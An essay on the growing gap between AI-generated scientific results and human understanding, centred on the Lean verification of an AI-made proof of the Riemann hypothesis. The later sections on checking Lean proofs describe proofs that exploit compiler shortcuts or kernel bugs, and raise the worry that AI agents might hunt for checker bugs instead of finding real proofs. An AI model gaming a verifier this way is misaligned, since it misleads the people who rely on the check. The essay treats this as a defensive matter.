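# Human Understanding and AI-Generated Science: The Comprehension Gap

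## Checking a result and understanding it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI model Claude. Other people verified the proof within a day, but nobody yet understands it in full. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers occur, was the best-known open problem in mathematics. Alpöge published no paper, only 17 million lines of code for a computer to check. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves the hypothesis and left explaining the proof's ideas to later work.

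The comprehension gap is the distance between what AI systems can produce and what human experts can understand. People who rely on a result that experts can't understand need some other basis for trusting it. Whether they can rely on it safely depends on whether they distinguish three things that used to come together.

### Correct, verified, understood

A result is correct if it is true, whether or not anyone knows it. Verifying it means establishing that it is correct, which a person, a program or a test can do. Someone understands the result if they grasp why it holds and can explain it, adapt it and say where it would fail.

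In mathematics the three tended to come together for a practical reason. As the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) point out in *After Math*, no mathematician could produce an enormously complicated valid proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. They distinguish a logical notion of proof, a chain of deductions that a mechanical procedure can check, from an intelligible notion, a set of ideas that experts can understand, pass on and build upon. When only people wrote proofs, having a proof in the logical sense was good evidence of having one in the intelligible sense, so proofs served as a proxy for understanding. According to Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, many mathematicians now think AI has undermined that role.

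Correctness, verification and understanding were never very tightly linked, though, as the four-colour problem shows. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces it to October 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties on a map and the question arose whether four colours are always enough to keep neighbouring regions distinct. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Gonthier recounts in *Formal Proof* that it took ten years for anyone to notice it was wrong. The claim was correct despite the flawed proof, and Kempe had still understood something, since Percy Heawood repaired his method well enough to prove that five colours suffice.

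### The four-colour theorem and surveyability

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois settled the question in 1976 with a proof by contradiction. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of configurations, which are small patterns of adjoining regions, and showed that any smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that each configuration is "reducible", meaning that any map containing it can be used to construct a smaller map that still needs five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours. The difficulty was that the list had 1,834 entries, according to *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026), and a computer program had to check every one.

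Appel recalled an early talk on the proof of the four-color theorem where listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were. The younger listeners' doubts had some basis, since readers later found several small errors in the part done by hand. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) retells the story and sets out the philosophical argument that followed the proof.

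The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four-colour theorem meant changing the sense of the word "proof". On the traditional view, a proof is convincing, a person can survey it, and a logician could write it out formally. The four-colour proof is convincing and could be written out formally, but nobody could work through the computer's part in a lifetime. Confidence in that part rests on evidence about how reliably the machine runs. Tymoczko concluded that the proof had brought an experiment into mathematics, and that people know the theorem roughly as they know a finding in natural science.

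Several philosophers disagreed. Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the verification of a proof. He argued that an argument does not become a new kind of argument because a student cannot follow it, and the same is true when a mathematician cannot follow a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought the novelty was exaggerated because calculation by hand also depends on fallible physical processes, so proofs had empirical elements long before 1976. Dag Prawitz accepted that people know the theorem only through experience, but argued that this does not make it less certain, since a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

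Secco and Pereira observe that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. They borrow O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local surveyability (one can check each step) and global surveyability (one can grasp why those steps are enough to prove the theorem). The first concerns verification, and the second concerns understanding. Teller's reply is persuasive about local surveyability, where a machine can stand in for a reader, but it does not address global surveyability. Even a lack of global surveyability may not be due to the computer. E. R. Swart argued that if the four-colour proof explains nothing, then neither does any other proof that works by exhausting a list of cases, including one short enough to do in one's head.

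Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who worked on computer simulation, later gave a more exact name to the condition that worried Tymoczko. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of the steps that bear on whether its outcome is justified. It is essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from knowing them all. Because the definition is relative to a person and a time, opacity can lessen as people learn more or as someone finds a shorter way to reach the result. Appel and Haken's calculation is opaque to any single reader even though no step in it is hard. Removing the opacity would not guarantee understanding, because someone who followed all 1,834 cases might still not know why four colors are enough.

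### The Kepler conjecture and the proof assistant

People worried that they could not follow the computation behind the four-colour theorem, but the Kepler conjecture exposed a more ordinary limit, the stamina of referees. The conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid that greengrocers use to stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined some 300 pages of text with a large body of computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After several years they reported that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not certify it and had run out of energy to continue. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

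Hales was not satisfied with 99 per cent, so he started Flyspeck, a project to check the whole argument by computer. The team completed it in 2014. De Toffoli and Duede describe the original proof as intelligible but hard to check. Experts could follow its strategy, so understanding came before verification, the reverse of what happened with the Riemann hypothesis.

Hales turned to a proof assistant, a program in which people write proofs as code so that a computer can check every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author first has to define an even number as one that equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*, then state the claim, and then prove it. If *a* = *k* + *k* and *b* = *m* + *m*, then *a* + *b* = (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*), which has the required form. A reader accepts that line at once, but the proof assistant breaks it down into single applications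 of fixed rules, here the rules for reordering and regrouping a sum. A small component called the kernel accepts or rejects each application. If the author has skipped a step that the program cannot fill in, the proof fails.

Most of the AI proofs of 2026 use a proof assistant called Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, explains in *Riemann con leche* that every Lean proof must pass through the kernel, the program that checks it. People therefore need to trust a small program instead of a long argument. Because trusting one piece of software is risky, Breitner adds, the developers recommend running other checkers as well. A person must still read the definitions and the final statement, since the kernel would also accept a proof about a badly chosen definition of "even".

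Gonthier formalized the four-colour theorem in this way in 2005, which largely settled doubts about its correctness. Such a check supports Tymoczko's three features unevenly. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) that any proof in such a system is formal by construction, and that a proof must usually meet a stricter standard to pass a machine check than to convince a knowledgeable mathematician. But only some of these proofs are surveyable, and those tend to be written in languages designed for legibility. The kernel can check a proof without anyone knowing why the theorem holds.

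### Thurston on what a proof is for

In the widely quoted *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one means to that end. He compared a collection of answers without understanding to a printout of the first 10,000 primes, which people new to computers like to make and then find they didn't want. He thought the controversy over the four-colour proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem. People wanted to understand why it held, and being told that it did was not enough for them.

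Thurston also thought that people are poor at checking the formal correctness of a proof but good at spotting weak points in its ideas, and that the mathematical community's confidence in proofs rests mainly on the second skill. If he was right, mathematicians who did not understand a proof could not reliably verify it either. Proof assistants now make it possible to verify a proof without understanding it. In 1994 Thurston could call formal proofs out of reach and mostly irrelevant. That is no longer true, but his claim about what people want from a proof does not depend on it.

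Thurston was defending his own work on three-dimensional spaces, which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used as a cautionary example of great insight with insufficient proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) describes this context as often forgotten. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to the needs of others. Someone who can rebuild a proof from a hint needs the written details less than others do. Jaffe and Quinn were complaining about ideas that lacked a checkable proof, and the Riemann proof has the opposite defect.

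*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) goes further than Thurston did, holding that a proof has epistemic value only if it contributes to mathematicians' understanding. That seems too strong. Thurston wanted understanding in addition to the knowledge that a theorem is true, which still gives that knowledge some value by itself.

### Where a gap comes from

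People may be unable to understand a result because it is too long to read. The Riemann proof is the extreme case. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says its 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. At one second per line, eight hours a day, reading it would take about 590 days. Written as ordinary mathematics, it comes to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. This length may turn out to be padding, in which case the proof could be shortened.

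Unfamiliar concepts are another obstacle, even in a short proof. When Thurston proved his theorem about three-dimensional spaces, the ideas came from a branch of geometry that most topologists regarded as arcane. "The infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community," he wrote. He mailed notes to about 1,200 people, and seminar participants reported spending three weeks on the details of a single section. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes while analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and that the reverse was true of other parts. These readers had to learn a way of thinking, which a shorter proof would not have taught them. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a first look, the Riemann proof draws on the full power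 of modern work in two of the most demanding areas of number theory and geometry, so its concepts may well be an obstacle in addition to its length.

Even when each result is readable, there may also be more results than people available to read them. The mathematician Huiberts (2026) complains in *This is normal bad work* that OpenAI spread 372 results over 719 documents without properly attributing the ideas in them. Thurston estimates that a specialist needs a few hours, or perhaps days, to understand a 15-to-20-page paper in their own subfield. At two days each, one person would need about three working years to understand 372 such papers, and no one person is a specialist in all of them.

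Rapid output of results harmed a field before AI as well. As a young man, Thurston proved theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were advising students to avoid the field because he was "cleaning out" the subject. Thurston thought interesting questions remained, and he blamed papers that assumed too much background and his failure to see that his colleagues wanted understanding and credit of their own. He believed that by 1994 few mathematicians understood anything close to what people in the field had understood at its height, although the theorems were in print and unrefuted.

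People who agree that AI systems are widening the gap disagree about what follows. Some think science will fill with claims that nobody can independently audit. Others think people can trust results they don't understand if the verification is good enough. The most hopeful view is that human understanding can catch up, with AI systems helping to explain their results.

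## The case that science will fill with claims nobody can audit

An audit is an examination of a claim and its grounds by someone who does not depend on the word of whoever made the claim. The argument that science will fill with claims nobody can audit is strongest when it rests on four premises:

1. AI systems produce more results each year, and the results are becoming more complex.
2. People's capacity to absorb results grows slowly or not at all.
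3. People need to understand results in order to find errors in them, extend them and know which questions to ask next.
4. Competition rewards companies and researchers for producing results more than for explaining them.

If output grows faster than people can absorb it, they will understand a shrinking share of it. That is a problem because, by premise 3, nobody could then find the errors in the rest or put it to good use. Premise 4 rules out the easy solution of companies and researchers slowing down until the explanations are ready.

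### Where the argument comes from

Parts of the argument are older than language models. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the movement to prove programs correct by machine. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it. In 1993 the science writer John Horgan announced "The Death of Proof" in *Scientific American*, partly because of machine-generated proofs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, objects that Horgan lumped together several largely unrelated trends, such as non-rigorous simulations and proofs by video.

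The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined the extreme case in a one-page story for *Nature*, written as an editorial in a journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans" with altered brains now do the research and share it by a digital link that ordinary brains can't use. Journals print translations, which puzzle even the most brilliant human readers. Human scientists have become interpreters who decipher old metahuman publications and take apart metahuman devices to learn how they work. The narrator defends this work, partly because people may notice applications that metahumans overlook. But the two groups in the story don't compete, so the interpreters can take as long as they like.

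In 2006, the website Edge asked scientists for their most dangerous idea. The mathematician Steven Strogatz responded with "The End of Insight", in which he wrote that even when computers help mathematicians settle what is true, people are less and less able to understand why. He feared that people would then have to accept findings on the authority of science itself.

Some writers describe this worry as a form of debt, a metaphor from software. *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) traces it to 1992, when the programmer Ward Cunningham told his boss that shipping first-time code was like going into debt. The debt was the understanding the programmers still lacked, and they repaid it by rewriting the code as they learned what it should do. If they didn't, the interest was the hours they spent working around immature code. In 2019 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain coined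 "intellectual debt" for knowledge that works although nobody can explain it. In September 2026 the mathematician Henry Cohn applied the metaphor to AI proofs in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*.

*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) applies the argument to science as a whole. In what Jeannot calls the craft model, a researcher chooses a question, designs and runs the experiments and interprets the results, using judgement at every step. In the pipeline model, AI agents do most of this and people supervise. Factory workers lost their grasp of the whole production process in a similar change, and Jeannot thinks researchers could lose theirs. Jeannot still favours AI-driven science, but treats addressing these worries as a condition for doing it responsibly.

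### Output and the capacity to absorb it

The clearest example of volume is the October 2026 OpenAI release that Huiberts complained about. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) return to their 1979 argument and count 722 manuscripts in the release, three more than Huiberts did. OpenAI reported that Lean had checked 162 of them, which leaves 560 to be checked another way. DeMillo and Lipton think AI has cut the cost of producing logical arguments to zero, while the attention needed to evaluate them is as limited as ever.

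Figures for the rest of science are less direct. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites a Stanford report that AI-related publications in the natural sciences grew by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000. At 25 per cent a year, they would double in about three years. But a paper can be AI-related because its authors studied AI or used it for one calculation, so the count shows how widely scientists have adopted AI but is weak evidence of how many claims they can't follow.

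As an example of complexity, Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, point to the computer check of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which ran to hundreds of millions of elementary steps. At 1,000 steps an hour, which they consider a generous reading speed, a person would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years, to read each hundred million steps. Experts still understood Hales's strategy because people had organised the proof around ideas that could be summarised. Yu and Jia suspect that AI proofs will be harder to compress, and they cite theorems showing that some true statements have only very long proofs within a given formal system. But the theorems don't show that AI systems are proving such statements, and a long AI proof may just be badly written.

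Cohn gives the best reason to think that people absorb ideas slowly. Nobody can gain deep understanding passively from a teacher, a book or a video, because each person has to question the ideas and reconstruct them. A better explanation shortens this work, but every reader still has to do it. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) agrees that people who insist on understanding can go only as fast as they understand, however good AI becomes, but guesses that mathematics could still go a lot faster with a person involved.

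Jeannot worries that capacity could even fall. If an AI system does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a university has a reason to hire fewer students and buy more computing. Output would rise at first, but years later fewer people would have the expertise to evaluate the AI systems. Jeannot presents this as a risk and gives no hiring figures showing that it has begun.

Auditing was also weak before AI agents arrived. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites a 2015 project in which only 36 per cent of psychology studies replicated with statistically significant results, and a survey of about 1,500 scientists in which more than 70 per cent had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment.

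### What people need understanding for

Premise 3 bundles together finding errors, extending results and choosing questions, and the case for understanding is not equally good for all of them.

DeMillo and Lipton use Euler's formula for solids with flat faces to illustrate the need to find errors. The formula is *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler was thinking of solids without holes or cavities, but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed another hundred years of counterexamples to work out which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton take this as a warning about badly defined terms, which a proof assistant can't detect. But to catch such a mistake, a person needs to understand the definitions and the statement,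 which is much less work than understanding the proof.

The need is greater in fields that have no proofs. Mo observes that people can't fully explain their own reasoning either, but colleagues can question them, and someone who keeps giving unreliable answers loses their reputation. An AI agent has no reputation to lose, and its explanation may not match how it reached the result, so an auditor has to judge the evidence directly. Other AI systems could help, but Jeannot points out that science corrects itself only if the checkers are largely independent of the people they check. If the same AI models propose the hypothesis, analyse the data and validate the conclusion, no stage will catch errors caused by a blind spot they share.

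Cohn's example of a result that others couldn't extend is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid. Other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, so it has had much less influence than such a result should have. The example is imperfect because many mathematicians also doubt that the proof is correct, which alone would stop them from building on it.

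Cohn's argument that understanding and usefulness are inseparable is harder to answer. Cohn holds that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. Non-mathematicians usually don't pose the mathematical question whose answer would help them most, which is why applied mathematics takes long collaboration between people with different expertise. Better verification doesn't solve this problem, because checking an answer doesn't show whether the question was the right one.

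"Inseparable" goes too far, though. Zittrain uses aspirin as an example of knowledge that is useful but may have consequences nobody foresees. Companies sold it for most of a century before anyone could explain how it worked. People could ask whether it relieved pain, and see that it did, without knowing the mechanism. Cohn's argument therefore applies best where people can't see for themselves whether an answer helps, as in most of pure mathematics.

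### Why nobody slows down to explain

Someone could in principle explain each AI result before the next one appeared, but Cohn finds current AI models much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. They often produce what Cohn calls "math slop", which may be correct and contain new ideas but is cryptic, poorly motivated and full of unnecessary complications. Working through it is slow and unpleasant, and mathematicians give less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it.

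*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes how this happens without AI. The mathematician David Bessis, who had already left academia to found a start-up, added a new theorem to the last slide of a conference talk as an informal remark, hoping that a younger mathematician would write up the proof. He later realized that announcing the result had removed anyone's incentive to do so. An AI company that releases hundreds of solutions may remove that incentive for hundreds of problems.

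Competition may also lead researchers to keep promising questions to themselves. Willison (2026) quotes Terence Tao's warning that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it, before the original project has reached its potential. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal. In a passage quoted by Goedecke (2026) in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, the signatories call solving problems a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding, and warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

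This is probably the easiest premise to make false. Cohn expects norms about credit to change, perhaps quickly. If universities and journals rewarded a good explanation as they now reward a new theorem, many more people would write good explanations.

### A five-year illustration

A backlog can build up fast. Suppose AI systems produce 100 verified results in the first year and double their output each year after that, while people manage to understand 100 results a year.

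| Year | New verified results | Total verified | Total understood | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 200 | 300 | 200 | 67% |
| 3 | 400 | 700 | 300 | 43% |
| 4 | 800 | 1,500 | 400 | 27% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 3,100 | 500 | 16% |

In this example, people never get worse at understanding, and they start with no backlog. But after five years they understand only 500 of 3,100 results, and after ten years they would understand about 1 per cent.

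A one-off improvement helps little. If people could understand 150 results a year from the start, they would have understood 700 after five years, or 23 per cent of the total. Steady improvement helps more. If their capacity grew by half every year, the share after five years would be 43 per cent, though it would keep falling unless understanding eventually grew as fast as output. Evidence that people are slow today therefore doesn't settle the argument, which depends on the two growth rates.

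The table also treats all results as equally important, so the 500 that people understand could include every one that matters. DeMillo and Lipton would add that the other 2,600 are not yet part of mathematics, because mathematicians have no duty to read whatever a company posts online. On that view, unread results are clutter until someone relies on them. But people can rely on them without deciding to. Jeannot warns that developers will train new AI models on accumulated results, including flawed ones, and that the errors will shape the hypotheses and experiments those models propose.

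### Could the gap grow 30,000-fold?

Mo gives a much larger estimate of the problem. Mo defines the "verification gap" as the distance between scientific output and people's ability to verify it. By what Mo calls a simple extrapolation, this gap could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 (2⁸ to 2¹⁵) within five years.

The exponents come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models on tasks that people have also done. METR rates each task by how long it took the people, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and Mo adds that it doubled every four months in 2024 and 2025. Over five years, the seven-month rate gives 8.6 doublings, which Mo rounds down to eight, and the four-month rate gives 15. Eight doublings multiply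 the horizon by 256, and 15 multiply it by 32,768.

The doubling times look fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include the considerable uncertainty about human completion times. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Small errors still compound over repeated doublings, so a doubling time 10 per cent shorter or longer than four months would put the five-year factor at about 104,000 or 13,000.

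Progress may also be slower on real work than on test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Mo's factor depends only on growth, so a constant discrepancy would not affect it, but slower growth would reduce it.

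Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not give the size of the verification gap, because Mo has to assume that the length of the tasks AI can do measures the burden of checking its work. METR measures how long a person takes to do a task, but checking the result can take far less time. Finding the two prime factors of a 200-digit number is extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying them. The horizon also leaves out the volume of work. A company that runs ten times as many AI agents creates ten times as much to check, even if their horizon stays the same. The burden could therefore grow more slowly or faster than Mo's range.

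METR's trend is also best established for tasks that are easy to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), developers have improved models most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers during training. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the rate of progress that Mo extrapolates may not hold for the work that is hardest to audit.

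Mo also assumes that people's checking capacity stays constant for five years. That is reasonable for unaided people, but Mo's own proposals would change it. They include automatic checks, human inspection of random samples, and full human review for high-stakes claims only. If such methods doubled checking capacity every year, it would grow 32-fold in five years, and the factors of 256 and 32,768 would shrink to 8 and 1,024. Mo's calculation shows how far verification would fall behind if nobody improved it and if checking took as much work as the research itself, but it doesn't predict that either condition will hold.

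### Which premise the rivals deny

People who think results can be trusted without being understood may accept that results are appearing faster than people can absorb them. But they deny premise 3, at least for errors, because they think a proof assistant or a well-designed test can find errors that no person understands. They still need to answer Cohn's argument about choosing questions.

People who think human understanding can catch up deny premise 2, that the capacity to absorb results grows slowly or not at all. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues this in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He points to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians understand it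 collectively, and Nguyen thinks a "village" of them could interpret an AI system's results in the same way. They would also have to want to do this work, so premise 4 must be false as well, or explaining results must at least become as rewarding as producing them.

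## The case that results can be trusted without being understood

There are two arguments for relying on results without understanding them. The first is that a proof assistant leaves so little to be taken on trust that a person can establish a theorem's truth without following its proof. The second is that people have always believed most of what they know for reasons that other people know and they don't. If either argument is right, understanding may still be valuable, but people don't need it to tell whether a result is correct.

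### What Lean leaves people to trust

Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms, which are complete records of proofs in Lean's logic. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician or an AI system produced the term. To know whether the Riemann proof is correct, a reader therefore needs to trust the kernel, the axioms the proof starts from and the statement it ends with, but doesn't need to judge how reliable Claude is.

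Lean has three standard axioms. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Quotient soundness lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as the same object. The axiom of choice supplies an element of any collection known to be non-empty, without specifying which. Most mathematicians use all three without mentioning them.

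An author can add other axioms, including false ones, or write "sorry" in place of a missing step. One command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the list also shows whether steps are missing. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a function whose compiled code gave a different answer from its logical definition. Any statement follows from such a contradiction, so Lean's editor put its tick marks beside a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof used a shortcut that accepts the compiler's answer to a calculation without checking it, so the kernel was not at fault. The shortcut appeared in the list as a fourth axiom.

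How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class and describes four increasingly strict checks.

| Check | What it catches | What can still go wrong |
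|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Missing steps in the theorem itself | Missing steps or false axioms in the results it uses |
| List of axioms | Missing steps and added axioms anywhere in the proof | Code that slips a theorem past the kernel |
| Replay of the compiled files through the kernel | Theorems that the kernel never saw | Corrupted files, or code that changes what the statement means |
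| Comparison with a trusted statement, using several kernels | Altered statements, and bugs that only some kernels have | A bug that all the kernels share, or a trusted statement that is itself wrong |

### How people checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a four-page note. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. This time, readers could examine 175,187 files of Lean code.

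Eight days earlier, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had explained how to test such a claim. The post, on a blog called Xena run by Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard, responded to OpenAI's release of 722 papers. About 325 of them, or 45 per cent, came with Lean code. That is twice the 162 that OpenAI reported as checked, perhaps because code attached to a paper need not cover its main result. AI-generated code is good evidence once someone has tested it, but nobody had systematically tested the code for many of OpenAI's papers. The post rejects both the view that Lean code guarantees a correct paper and the view that bugs in Lean make the code worthless.

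The Lean and Mathlib communities applied the post's four criteria to the Riemann proof:

1. The formal statement is a correct statement of the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one.
4. The proof is valid.

On the first criterion, Alpöge had an advantage that most authors lack. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes it. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number *s*, if

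- ζ(*s*) = 0,
- *s* is not equal to −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and
- *s* ≠ 1,

then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Here ζ is the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It has well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which the hypothesis leaves out. Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so the formula needs *n* + 1 to begin at −2. If someone had typed *n* + 2 by mistake, the statement would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2. The last condition is there because ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something at every point. A mathematics student could check all of this without reading any of the proof, but the formula relies on Mathlib's definitions of ζ, the complex numbers and much else. The proof's five main theorems include a generalization of the hypothesis to a wider family of functions. Sutherland's file of those five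 statements and everything they depend on contains 51,692 declarations.

Compiling the code was the simplest step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files without an error, and the five theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official copies, which rules out a doctored library.

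For the third criterion, community members wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement exactly. The check was needed because Lean lets authors redefine notation, so one line among the 17 million could have made a different theorem look like the Riemann hypothesis.

The fourth criterion required some care because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, and a hostile author could use this to tamper with the computer doing the check. The checkers therefore worked on an export, a 62-gigabyte file that lists the definitions and proofs as data that cannot run. Nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently of the official one, accepted the whole export in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. A newer kernel, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads.

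A third kernel, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and its sister kernel con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support one type of definition in the proof. Sutherland's con-leche result came from a newer version, and the communities' statement the next day listed both kernels among those that had checked the proof.

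*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo with the same result. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Anthropic's AI helped check the company's own proof. But Sutherland published the export and the logs, and Rubinstein published the scripts, so anyone can repeat the work without Claude and nobody has to take Alpöge's or Anthropic's word that the theorem is true. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export file. By comparison, the referees of Hales's proof could not certify it.

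### Bugs in the checkers

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was bogus, but Lean's official kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

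The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had an unrelated bug. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the kernel bug could defeat even the strictest of the four checks. De Moura still recommends independent kernels, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. He also advises people to keep the kernels up to date.

The benefit of using several kernels depends on how independent they are. Suppose three kernels each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting the same false proof. If their bugs are unrelated, the chance that all three accept it is one in a billion. If all three contain the same copied code, that chance could still be 1 in 1,000. For example, lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel, from which its author had adapted the relevant part. Even kernels with unrelated bugs offer less protection against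 someone who looks for a proof that exploits all the bugs at once, as Kumar's did.

A better solution is to prove that a kernel works. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes Con-leche as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent, which means that it can't accept a contradiction. The proof covers programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the compiler that turns it into a running program. Con-ron, a translation of Con-leche into another programming language, guards against compiler mistakes, since two unrelated compilers are unlikely to have the same bug.

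Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision, so one company's AI models wrote both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. This is less worrying because nanoda also accepted the Riemann proof, and the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. The consistency proof has to assume that set theory is consistent. Ordinary mathematics makes much the same assumption, and Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

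Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent look for a bug in Lean's kernel unless someone asked it to, though some people worry that agents might do so because it is easier than finding a proof. If the Riemann proof were invalid, it would have to exploit bugs in several kernels, including two proven consistent. No one has found any sign that it does, so its correctness is about as well established as any theorem's.

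### A valid proof of the wrong statement

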